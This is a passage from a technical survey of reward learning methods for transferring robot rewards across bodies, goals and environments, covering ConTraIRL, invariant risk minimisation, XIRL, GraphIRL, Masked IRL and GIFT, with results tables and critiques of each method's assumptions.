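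Even 62% is a modest success rate for a robot that works next to a disabled person. The higher percentages on the running robots measure return, which increases gradually with speed, so they do not imply that ConTraIRL would complete a task like this reliably.

### Labels that someone has to supply

ConTraIRL requires a label for each trajectory's dynamics and goal. Gui and colleagues showed that an engineer can sometimes infer the dynamics labels. They grouped the expert states by their joint readings, using the known number of bodies, and then matched the groups to the bodies by running random actions on each body. This correctly labeled 95.6% of the trajectories. In a separate test, they corrupted up to 15% of the labels, and ConTraIRL's returns declined more slowly than those of the other methods, so a few wrong labels are tolerable. But joint readings distinguish bodies unusually well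 when the bodies differ in which joints work. A change in friction would be harder to detect this way.

The phase labels require more knowledge. Gui and colleagues divide each behaviour into 20 stages, using fixed rules based on measurements such as joint angles, velocities, object positions and elapsed time. The rules differ between bodies so that each label refers to the same stage for an ant with one working leg as for a more capable ant. Whoever writes the rules must already know which states of the two ants correspond, although learning an abstraction was meant to provide much of that knowledge.

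The paper's two versions also define phase differently. In the shorter version, phase is the fraction of the run that has elapsed, which does not indicate where a leg is in its stride. Both versions report identical returns for ConTraIRL, TraIRL, C-AIRL and SFM, so it is unclear which definition produced them.

### How much the anchors contribute

Gui and colleagues varied the number of anchors on the Half Cheetah. These are the returns as percentages of the expert's:

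| Share of one target trajectory | TraIRL | C-AIRL | SFM | ConTraIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 34% | 31% | 53% |
| 5% | 4% | 9% | 5% | 27% |

ConTraIRL leads by the most at 10% and 5%, which is better evidence for separating the factors than its small lead at 20%. But its return falls by almost half when the anchors are halved. The results therefore show that ConTraIRL can make good use of a little target data, but not that it can construct a reward for a new combination from the sources alone.

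Gui and colleagues explain that the sources may not be enough, because even a combination of familiar factors can lead the robot into states that no source expert visited. Nothing in the source data determines how to score those states. The same lack of coverage also affects transfer with a fixed goal.

None of the six baselines learns from the anchors alone, which would help show how much the sources add. A standard Half Cheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so 20% of it is 200 states. f-IRL had already matched the Half Cheetah expert using a single full trajectory. If f-IRL also did well with 200 states from the target, the sources would add little at that setting.

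### Other ways to tell the learner about a new goal

Every successful method for handling a new goal or an unfamiliar body so far has used some information about the target. When an ant had to run on a leg that never worked in the sources, Gui and Doshi retrained TraIRL's encoder with one full target demonstration. ConTraIRL needs only a fifth of a trajectory, but it also needs the labels. The bonus for scratching an itch required neither demonstrations nor labels, but someone had to specify which states counted as success. Those states are easy to specify when the goal is a place on a forearm, but much harder when it is a style of movement.

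Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, use a few target demonstrations in place of a goal label. Their method, MPG, trains a discriminator on demonstrations of many related tasks. It takes one demonstration and a state-action pair, and estimates whether an expert at the demonstrated task would produce that pair. For a new task, the engineer supplies a target demonstration, and the discriminator's output d becomes part of the reward:

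R = d(s, a) + λ (p(s) − p(s′))

p(s) estimates the number of steps from the state to the nearest expert state, multiplied by a small constant. If that constant is 0.1, moving from three steps away to two adds 0.1λ to the reward. This guides the robot when it is far from any expert state. Apart from discounting, the second term is potential shaping with the potential −λp, so the information about the goal has to come from d and the target demonstrations.

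MPG's success rate averaged 81.2% across maze, block-stacking and robot-arm tasks, 24.7 percentage points higher than the best baseline for each task. MPG does not need to run policies in the related tasks, whereas TraIRL and ConTraIRL train policies in every source. However, MPG's demonstrations must include actions. Liu and Zhang varied object positions, table layouts and starting poses but not the robot's body, and a reward that depends on actions may not transfer to a different body.

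## Other training signals for shared features: causal invariance and progress in video

TraIRL trains its features to reconstruct the state and to separate the expert from the learner. Both objectives can favour a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the sources but is unrelated to the goal. Two other lines of research use different training signals. Causal invariance methods keep only the features that have the same link to expert behaviour in every source, and video methods keep the features that show how far a task has progressed.

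### An accurate reward for the wrong behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how much damage an accidental feature can do. They learned rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. For each task, they generated pairs of trajectories, labeled the better one in each pair using the true reward, and fitted a reward that predicted these labels. They then trained new policies on the learned reward.

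| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the tip of an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward scored the worse behaviour higher, so poor training does not explain the failures. The new policy earned 277 under the learned reward, while a policy trained on the true reward earned only 124.

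Nearly all the feeding trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions fell along with the distance between them. The reward network used the signed difference, so the robot could earn more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the arm task, removing inputs that do not affect the true reward, such as joint angles, greatly improved the policy.

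*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such failures to one in the game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

More data of the same kind would not help much, since Tien and colleagues already used 52,326 comparisons per task. A second source with the robot on the patient's other side would help more, because it would reverse the sign of the difference without changing the distance.

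### The same link in every source

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training method for classifiers. Its example is a network that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them and fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photos stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference shows that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. Pooling the photos hides this difference. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore keeps data from different sources separate and looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every source.

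Suppose a classifier must tell an expert ant's states from a learner's, given equal numbers of each. It has two yes-or-no features, whether the torso is moving fast and whether leg 0 is bent. The table shows how often each feature alone classifies a state correctly.

| Feature | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso is moving fast | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Leg 0 is bent | 90% | 80% | 10% |

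The percentages come from Colored MNIST, a standard test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape corresponds to the torso, and its colour to the leg. According to *Fishr* (2021), a model should ideally ignore the colour, which would make it 75% accurate in the target.

On data pooled from the sources, leg bend is the better single feature, giving the right answer 85% of the time, but it is wrong 90% of the time in the target. IRM detects this problem using only the sources. A fast torso indicates an expert with 75% probability in both sources, so the same rule is best in both. That isn't true of a bent leg, which indicates an expert with 90% probability in one source and 80% in the other.

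In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss:

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here f is the prediction and R_e(f) is its average error in source e. The derivative is zero when scaling the prediction slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that source. In the ant example, expert states are coded as +1 and learner states as −1, the features are coded the same way, and the error is squared error. The best prediction from the torso feature is 0.5 times the feature in both sources. The best prediction from the leg feature is 0.8 times the feature in the first source, 0.6 times in the second, and 0.7 times on the pooled data.

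| Prediction | Error, first source | Error, second source | Penalty before weighting | Total with λ = 0 | Total with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × torso | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 × leg | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.039 | 1.02 | 4.94 |

Without the penalty, the leg wins. With a large enough weight, the torso does.

IRM has a different requirement from TraIRL, which works best when the experts' features have similar distributions in every instance. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance, because the distribution of a true cause may change between sources. For example, a healthy Half Cheetah runs faster than a damaged one, even though both experts aim for speed.

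### Several demonstrators with different habits

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, apply IRM to reward learning. They consider experts who share a goal but differ in their habits. If most of them take the same corridor, corridor states are common in the pooled demonstrations, and the learned reward is higher there. The corridor then looks like part of the goal, although the higher reward only reflects the habits of the experts who supplied the most data.

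They treat each demonstrator as a separate source and add IRM's penalty. For a maximum-entropy reward that is a weighted sum of features, the penalty for source e has a simple form:

‖ (average feature totals of expert e) − (average feature totals under the model) ‖²

In their first test, three groups of experts crossed a grid from one corner to the opposite one by different routes. The groups provided 40, 10 and 1 trajectories according to the text, but 400, 25 and 3 according to a figure caption. With the smaller numbers, a model fitted to the pooled data takes the first group's route 78% of the time. The first group always takes that route and the others never do, so a feature that equals 1 for that route and 0 for any other has a penalty of 0.22² + 0.78² + 0.78², or about 1.3. A feature for reaching the goal has no penalty because its total is the same in every group.

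The penalty gave the learned reward a smoother shape that took all three routes into account, whereas the reward learned without it overfitted the demonstrated paths. Ovinnikov and colleagues judged these rewards by eye and did not train policies in an altered grid, so the comparison illustrates the penalty's effect more than it tests whether the reward transfers.

Their update rule also makes it less clear why the method works. Let C be the difference between the expert's and the model's density in each state, and let φ be a single feature's value in each state. The penalty is then (C·φ)². With C held fixed, its derivative with respect to φ is 2(C·φ)C, but the paper gives 2‖C‖²φ. A step against the published gradient shrinks the feature by the same proportion in every state, whether or not the experts differ there. If the code follows the paper, the smoother rewards may come from this uniform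 shrinkage. However, an ordinary penalty on large weights did not have the same effect, so how the shrinkage varies during training may matter.

The main experiments used simulated robots, with ten expert trajectories per robot. Ovinnikov and colleagues added the penalty to AIRL's discriminator, learned a reward, randomly altered the masses of the robot's body parts and then trained a new policy. They compared this penalty with a smoothness penalty, which limits how fast the discriminator's output can change and uses no information about sources. The table gives returns under the true reward.

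| Robot | Expert | AIRL alone | With smoothness penalty | With invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty clearly improves on plain AIRL for most of the robots, but smoothness alone provides most or all of the gain for the Walker, Hopper and Half Cheetah. The Humanoid provides the strongest evidence for invariance. On the Ant, the lead over smoothness is uncertain because the results vary so much between the five training runs. When the joint ranges changed instead of the masses, the Ant's return was only 156 even with the invariance penalty.

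The penalty did not significantly affect performance in the original dynamics. An engineer could not have seen its benefit from the sources, as with TraIRL's autoencoder loss.

The engineer also could not have chosen the invariance penalty's weight in the same way. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 100 and report the best ones for each robot. They say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to choose the weight. The invariance penalty also had more settings to choose from, because they could combine each weight with different amounts of smoothness.

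The demonstrations are another weakness. To make them diverse, Ovinnikov and colleagues added random noise to 30% of a trained expert's actions. Random noise does not create systematic habits, such as a preference for one corridor, so the robot experiments contain little of the problem the penalty is meant to solve.

They suggest that the method also suits experts with different dynamics, but its central assumption is harder to defend in that case. In the earlier speed example, one expert spends 60% of its time at speed 2 and the other 50%. If a learner spends a third of its time at each speed, a state at speed 2 has a 64% chance of coming from the expert in the first instance and a 60% chance in the second. Both experts want to go fast, but because the link between speed and expert behaviour varies, a strong enough penalty would penalise speed as a feature too.

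### How many sources expose a false link

With few sources, a false link can also look stable by coincidence. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with some stable features and d unstable ones, whose averages differ between sources. The classifier observes a linear mixture of all the features. Even with unlimited data, IRM is sure to discard the unstable features only if there are more than d sources. With d or fewer, some combination of unstable features passes the test, and a classifier that uses it predicts the label better than one that uses only the stable features.

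For example, suppose two leg features average 2 and 1 on expert states in the first source and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed on learner states. Neither feature has a constant relationship to the expert across sources, but their sum averages 3 in both. If the features also vary equally around their averages, the same classifier on the sum is best in both sources, and the penalty is zero. In a target where the expert averages are −1 and −2, this classifier would label expert states as learner states. A third source with averages of 2 and 2 would have exposed the problem by making the penalty positive.

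The Ant has 27 state variables. If forward speed were the only stable one, this rule would require at least 27 sources, but Gui and Doshi's largest experiment used ten.

Neural networks make the problem worse, because they can use different features in different regions. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that relies on the stable features near the training data and on the unstable ones everywhere else. With 100 unstable features, it can differ from the ideal predictor on as few as four in a million training examples, so the penalty barely changes. In a source far enough from the others, it uses the unstable features for almost all inputs. If those features are strongly linked to the label and the links reverse in that source, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time or more. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. A reward network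 could likewise use different features in states that no source covers.

Later work lowered the number of sources needed in the linear case. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) compares how much the features spread around their averages in each source. The stable features have the same spread in every source. If the spread of the unstable features differs between two sources, subtracting one source's covariance matrix from the other's cancels the stable directions and leaves only the unstable ones. Two sources are then enough for any d. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021), which also makes extra assumptions about the spread, needs a number of sources that grows with the logarithm of d.

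These assumptions suit robots poorly. The spread of forward speed probably differs between a damaged and a healthy runner, and subtracting the covariances would then mark speed as unstable.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the practical IRM penalty can miss natural invariances in very simple problems and generalise worse than pooling. In one version of Colored MNIST in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), pooling had a test loss of 0.73 and the IRM penalty 0.69, while a predictor that used only the stable features had 0.24. A classifier that always answers 50% also gets 0.69, so the penalty had removed the useful features along with the colour. The paper's alternative criterion reached 0.29.

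### Aligning videos of different bodies

Progress through a task, as seen in video, is a training signal that needs no comparison between expert and learner. People and robots may move differently when they sweep a table, but they all begin with a dirty table and end with a clean one. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns features that record how far such a task has progressed. It trains on videos of different bodies completing the same task, without labels for the actions, the bodies or the stages.

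An encoder φ turns each frame into 32 numbers. The training loss, temporal cycle-consistency, then tests whether frames from two videos match up:

1. Pick frame t in video A and compute its features.
2. Find the closest features in video B. To keep the step differentiable, take a weighted average of B's frames in which closer ones count far more.
3. From that average, find the closest frame in video A in the same way.
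4. The loss is the squared difference between the number of the frame found and t.

A small example has two videos of three frames each and a single feature.

| Feature in video A | Feature in video B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 | under 0.001 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 10, 12, 14 | 1.67 |

The first encoder measures progress, and every frame returns to itself. The second gives all frames the same value, so each one returns to the middle of the video. The third mixes progress with the body's identity, and every frame of video A returns to its last frame.

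The loss does not remove all information about the body. A second feature that is 0 throughout video A and 10 throughout video B would add the same amount to every squared distance and leave the loss unchanged. With a new body, such a feature would lower the reward by a constant, which does no harm if all runs have the same length. The feature could do harm if its value changed during the run.

After training, Zakka and colleagues freeze the encoder and average the features of all the final frames to get a goal g. The reward is

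r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where κ sets the scale, based on how far the first frames are from g. This is an abstract reward in the sense used so far, with φ applied to an image of the state. The policy itself receives the positions of the agent and the objects.

Their main test is a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone. The agent has one of four bodies, which are a long stick, a medium stick, a short stick and a two-armed gripper. Experts with the long stick need 48 steps on average and those with the gripper need 111, because the long stick can push all the blocks at once. Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on 1,000 videos from each of three bodies and used the reward to train a policy for the fourth.

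In all four cases, the unseen body learned faster with XIRL's reward than with the other learned rewards, and at least as fast as with the true reward. The true reward counts the blocks in the zone, so it stays at zero until the first one arrives, whereas XIRL's reward increases while a block is still moving toward the zone.

The method also worked with human videos. In a simulated pushing task, a robot arm learned faster with it than with RLV, an earlier method that requires people to match human and robot frames by hand. The RLV figures came from the original RLV paper, which used a different implementation of SAC, so the comparison is approximate. Zakka and colleagues also filmed nine hands and tools moving pens from a table to one cup and then to another. On new videos, leaving the pens in the first cup earned about half the reward of finishing. They did not train a policy on a physical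 robot.

A reward for closeness at every step can rank behaviors differently from a reward for finishing. Suppose a run lasts 50 steps. A robot that quickly gets close and stays there at −0.1 per step collects −5. Another robot spends 20 steps at −0.5 preparing and then completes the task, for a total of −10. The robot that never finishes therefore scores higher under the learned reward. Potential shaping based on progress would avoid this if combined with a reward for completion, but someone would have to define completion.

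XIRL also assumes that every video ends in success, because failed endings would shift g. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) examines the case where some videos do not.

### Objects instead of pixels

XIRL's encoder works on whole images, so a different colour or background can alter the reward even when the task is the same. In *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) measured this by changing both the look of the sweeping task and the agent's body. With XIRL's reward, the gripper succeeded in 35% of attempts and the long stick in 56%.

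Their method, GraphIRL, replaces each image with a list of objects. A detector draws a box around every object, and the encoder receives the corners of the boxes and the distances between their centres. One small network processes each object, another processes each pair, and the features are the average of their outputs. The alignment loss and the distance to the goal are the same as in XIRL. Success rose to 58% for the gripper and 99% for the long stick. When Kumar and colleagues swapped the two settings and learned from the varied videos, GraphIRL was best for three of the four bodies.

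They also learned rewards from 162 to 256 human videos per task, trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical robot arm. The table gives successes out of 15 attempts.

| Task on the physical robot | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a marker | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Push a cube to a marker | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Put a peg in a box | 1 | 9 | 8 |

GraphIRL clearly outperforms XIRL here. It also beat the hand-written reward at pushing, which Kumar and colleagues emphasise, but a lead of two successes could easily be chance. Their simulation gives better evidence, with success rates of 83% for GraphIRL and 51% for the hand-written reward. Modelling pairs of objects contributed to this result. After 500,000 training steps instead of the usual 800,000, GraphIRL succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 61% for a version with a plain network.

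The boxes are themselves an abstraction that an engineer chose before any training. They discard colour and texture, but also whether a cup is full or how hard a gripper squeezes. During policy training, the simulator supplied the exact positions of the objects, so the reward was not exposed to a detector's mistakes. Language-guided masks also build in prior knowledge about which inputs matter, but they take it from a description of the task.

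### What each signal takes to be constant

The methods make different assumptions about what stays the same when the body or the surroundings change.

| Method | Should be the same in every instance | A change that violates this |
|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | How often experts visit each feature value | A healthy robot runs faster than the damaged ones |
| Invariance penalty | How strongly a feature value indicates an expert | A speed that is excellent for a damaged robot is mediocre for a healthy one |
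| XIRL and GraphIRL | The order of the stages and the features of a finished task | The objects must end up in a different place |

Progress is a natural training signal for sweeping or pouring, where bodies that move at very different speeds pass through the same stages. It does not suit the running robots, because the last frame of a run looks like any other and so gives no goal against which to measure progress.

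A change of goal is also a problem for XIRL and GraphIRL, which Gui and colleagues criticise on the same grounds as TraIRL. If half the videos ended with the blocks on the left, at a feature value of −1, and half on the right, at +1, the average goal would be 0, so the reward would be highest for blocks left in the middle, where no demonstrator wanted them.

Preferences about how to carry out a task are harder still to learn from progress. Suppose the delivery robot's demonstrations do include people, and the experts always keep two metres away from them. This distance stays the same as the delivery proceeds, so it does not help to align the videos, and the encoder is not trained to keep it. The invariance penalty has a better chance of preserving the preference. A learner that has not yet acquired it will sometimes come close to people, which will distinguish the learner from the expert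 in every busy source building.

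## Letting people and language models say which features matter

A demonstration is good evidence about how to act, but much weaker evidence about which parts of the state the demonstrator cares about. Suppose a person guides a robot arm holding a mug of coffee in a curve around a laptop. They may want to keep the mug away from the laptop, bring it close to somebody on the other side, do both, or simply like curved paths. Further demonstrations with the laptop and the other person in new places would separate these explanations, but the demonstrator could also just say "Stay away from the laptop." That sentence also identifies the inputs that the reward can ignore, which TraIRL, the invariance penalties and the video methods must all infer from data.

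### Teaching features before teaching the reward

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), people taught a robot arm one feature at a time. To teach distance from a laptop, a person starts with the gripper directly above it and moves the arm away until the distance feels right. The feature's value should fall steadily along this path, so every pair of states on it is a training example. A path of 39 states, the average length in the expert tests, contains 741 pairs, which helps explain why ten paths per feature were enough.

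Twelve people taught three features in a simulator. Rewards built on their features were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from an expert's full demonstrations on the physical arm. But the participants had technical backgrounds and taught features the researchers had described to them. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to teaching a whole reward from scratch.

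*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) asked people which two of three trajectories were most alike, because people cannot always break a preference down into features. A network then learned features that place those two closer to each other than to the third. Ten people answered 100 questions each, and these features predicted the true ones about twice as well as those of an untrained network. In simulation, starting from an autoencoder helped on a small grid but hurt on a robot arm with 2,037 inputs per trajectory. TraIRL's autoencoder handles far fewer inputs, so this result is a reason to be cautious about using it on richer states.

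A language model can select the relevant features much faster than a person can. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a person describes the task, GPT-4 picks the relevant objects from a list, and a program blanks out everything else in the camera image. In a study with 18 people, this took them much less time than listing the objects by hand, and the policies learned about equally well. However, the method copies behaviour, so it produces no reward that a different robot could train on.

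### A penalty for using the wrong inputs

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to rewards. A robot arm carries a mug across a table, and the state consists of 19 numbers: the position and orientation of the gripper, the positions of a person and a laptop, and the height of the table. Each demonstration comes with an instruction ℓ. GPT-4o takes the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers and outputs a relevance mask m, which is 1 for each number that matters and 0 for the others.

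A single reward network r(s | ℓ) takes both the state and the instruction, so it can serve many preferences. Its training loss is the maximum-entropy IRL loss plus λ times the average over demonstrations of

Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s^(j) | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

where s^(j) is the state s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to input j. The factor 1 − m_j is zero for relevant inputs, so the penalty applies only to the irrelevant ones.

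Suppose the instruction is to stay away from the laptop, but the network has accidentally learned to add 0.4 to the reward for each unit of the person's x-coordinate. Adding 0.5 to that coordinate changes the reward by 0.2, which adds 2 to the loss for that state when λ = 10, the value Hwang and colleagues used in simulation. The same change to the laptop's coordinate adds nothing to the loss, however much it changes the reward. Training therefore weakens the reward's dependence on the person's position without weakening its dependence on the laptop's.

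When the penalty is near zero, the learned reward is close to an abstract reward whose φ keeps only the inputs in the mask. This φ changes with the instruction, whereas TraIRL's stays fixed after training. The match is imperfect because the penalty measures only the effect of changing one input at a time. If the person's x and y coordinates are both zero in every demonstration, a reward containing their product incurs no penalty, since changing either one alone leaves the product at zero. But the product would affect the reward in a room where neither coordinate is zero.

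Hwang and colleagues also tried setting the masked inputs to zero, which is simpler than using the penalty. This worked well with correct masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, especially when there were many demonstrations. If an input is removed by mistake, the network cannot learn to use it, however many demonstrations there are. With the penalty, the network still receives the input and can learn to use it if the demonstrations are hard to explain otherwise. The weight λ thus sets how much the mask influences training relative to the demonstrations.

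### Fewer demonstrations, tested on familiar hardware

Hwang and colleagues simulated preferences over five features: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature can be favoured, avoided or ignored, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one that ignores everything. They measured the win rate, the share of trajectory pairs in which the learned reward scores the truly better trajectory higher. The baseline, LC-RL, which uses the same network and instructions but no mask, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach the same win rate as the masked method.

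They also had two experts guide a physical arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. For each new preference, the learned reward picked a trajectory from a test set. Regret is how far that trajectory's true reward falls below the best in the set. With GPT-4o's masks, regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's, and with correct masks it was 59.4% lower, so better masks would reduce it further.

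Neither measure involves training a new policy on the reward, so neither could expose an error like the one Tien and colleagues found in their feeding task. No demonstrator would have recorded a spoon moving behind a patient's head. These experiments varied the table layout but not the arm, so they also do not show whether a masked reward transfers to different dynamics. An instruction to run forward might well lead a language model to mask an ant's leg angles, but Hwang and colleagues did not test this.

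### When the instruction is vague

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" or "Table". To clarify them, Hwang and colleagues give GPT-5 the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two endpoints. If the demonstration passes farther from the table than the shortest path does, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table". If the demonstration avoids several objects, the model can return several instructions.

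The clarified instruction was correct 76.4% of the time. The table shows the quality of the resulting masks. Precision is the share of inputs in the mask that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that are in the mask.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Suppose four inputs matter, such as the horizontal positions of the gripper and the laptop. At these rates, a clear instruction produces a mask with about five inputs, including all four, while a vague one produces a mask with about seven and sometimes misses one of the four. Even the mask from a vague instruction rules out about 12 of the 19 inputs, so an imprecise mask can still reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

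If the mask includes an irrelevant input, the learner needs more data, but leaving out a relevant input can remove a preference from the reward. Clarification reduced only the first kind of error. Recall fell slightly, by about as much as chance would explain, although *Masked IRL* describes clarification as improving every measure.

On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than LC-RL with vague ones. This comparison somewhat favors Masked IRL, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers. It also covered only six preferences, each about a single object. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but some instructions are too vague for any model to resolve from one demonstration.

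### Matching new objects to familiar ones

A mask selects among inputs that already have a meaning for the reward, so it does not help when the target contains a new kind of object. *GIFT*, which Fin Amin, Nathaniel Dennler and Andreea Bobu published in March 2026, addresses this case. It leaves the learned reward unchanged and alters the description of the state instead:

1. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary trajectories, such as shortest paths, and summarises the intent behind the difference, for example "pack art supplies".
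2. It writes a question that groups objects by that intent, such as whether something is an art supply.
3. It matches each object in the new scene to a training object with the same role, or labels it a distractor.
4. The old reward scores the new trajectory as if it contained the matched objects, in the positions of the new ones.

This matching is also a state abstraction, because all objects matched to the paintbrush share one abstract state. The person's intent determines which objects match. For example, modelling clay matches the paintbrush when the person is packing art supplies, but is a distractor when they are setting aside painting supplies.

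Amin and colleagues tested GIFT in simulation with more than 50 objects. The baselines matched objects by how similar their images or names were, or used the language model without an inferred intent. GIFT's win rate was 7% higher than the next best method's for carrying a mug and sweeping objects away from a spill, and 20% higher for packing a backpack and filling a drawer. The last two tasks each had two possible intents, such as storing valuables or storing electronics, so common sense alone was less likely to suggest the right match.

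The other methods' errors came from superficial similarities. A broomstick looks like a paintbrush, a toothbrush has a similar name to one, and a paper ring resembles a diamond ring more closely than a laptop does, although the laptop is the valuable object. Even when Amin and colleagues used the correct answers to set these methods' similarity thresholds, avoiding one kind of error led to others. They also inferred intents from demonstrations on a physical robot arm. Among small sets of unseen objects, the resulting rewards favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone.

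### Where matching by intent can fail

GIFT depends on a summary at the right level of generality, and Amin and colleagues report that language models vary unpredictably in how general their summaries are. In the mug task, the true intent was to keep liquids away from anything sensitive to water. If the summary mentions only electronics, the method treats a paper notebook as a distractor, and the arm may carry coffee over it. GIFT has no measure of confidence and cannot decline to make a match. The experiments supplied the name of every object, so they did not test how the method handles errors in recognising objects from camera images.

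Even with the correct intent, GIFT can treat objects as equivalent when their rewards should differ. A craft knife is an art supply, so GIFT might match it to the paintbrush and give it the same reward. But if the demonstrator would want the blade to point away from people, the two objects should not have equal rewards in every position. Amin and colleagues prompt only for a matching role, which is a weaker condition than the equal rewards an abstract reward requires.

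*GIFT* includes an error bound, but it does not address these failures. It limits the difference between the reward after matching and the reward the old network would have given the new object directly. That second reward is the arbitrary output the method is meant to avoid, so being close to it does not show that the reward after matching is right. The implementation also rates similarity as either 0 or 1. Every match has a similarity of 1, so the bound is zero whether the match is right or wrong.

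### What people leave unsaid

The main objection to relying on stated features is that people rarely state all of them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) treats what people choose to describe as a sign of which features matter to them. This is reasonable, but what they leave out is harder to interpret. Somebody who says "Stay away from the laptop" has not mentioned that the arm could hit a bystander. A mask that accurately reflects the instruction therefore omits the bystander's position, and the penalty trains the reward to ignore it. The result is the same as for the delivery robot whose source buildings were empty, except that here the bystander may be present in every demonstration. Hwang and colleagues' simulations could not reveal this problem because the true rewards depended only on features that the instructions described.

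A feature can also matter in some situations but not in others. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a stove that a robot should avoid only when it is hot. If a mask keeps the distance to the stove but drops its temperature, the learned reward cannot be right. Their method learns an adjusted version of each feature by showing people two states and asking which one respects the feature better. When the stove is off, the adjusted distance feature should rate every distance as equally good. In simulation, the method matched the baselines' accuracy with a tenth as many preference questions. Twelve people also used it to teach the robot their own preferences.

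One reply to the objection is that the learner can detect when its features are insufficient. In Bobu and colleagues' 2020 method, the robot asks for a new feature when no weighting of the known ones explains a person's correction well. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the missing feature. The model compares the demonstration with the best trajectory under the current reward, names one feature that explains the difference and writes code to compute it. IRL then fits new weights, and the cycle repeats until the two trajectories are close.

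Peng and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that should keep away from a laptop, scoring trajectories from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With new destinations, the method scored 0.90, compared with 0.40 for a reward learned on the full state and 0.53 when the language model listed all the features in advance. When the relevant feature was distance from a person and the person had moved, the method scored only 0.53, no better than a reward written entirely by the language model. The test for stopping used the true features, so in practice a person would have to judge whether the trajectories were close enough. Peng and colleagues say the method works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants.

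Both methods need a demonstration or correction that the current features cannot explain. Demonstrations in an empty building are easy to explain without a feature for people, so neither method would detect that one is missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) offers a more promising method for this case, ASQ, which identifies features that the demonstrations provide too little information about and requests new demonstrations aimed at them. If distance to people is on the robot's list of features, the lack of data about it should prompt a request. A language model could plausibly supply such a list, because most of what people leave unsaid is common knowledge. It could not supply the missing weight, though, since knowing that distance to people matters does not determine how large the penalty should be.

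### When the demonstrator pictures a different world

Even a complete list of features can lead to the wrong reward if the demonstrator misunderstands the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who always prefers a certain bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can be reached only through a building, and she does not know that the building is unlocked. So she buys her coffee at the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

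The remedy that Rane and colleagues propose is to infer the reward R together with the dynamics as the demonstrator pictures them, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

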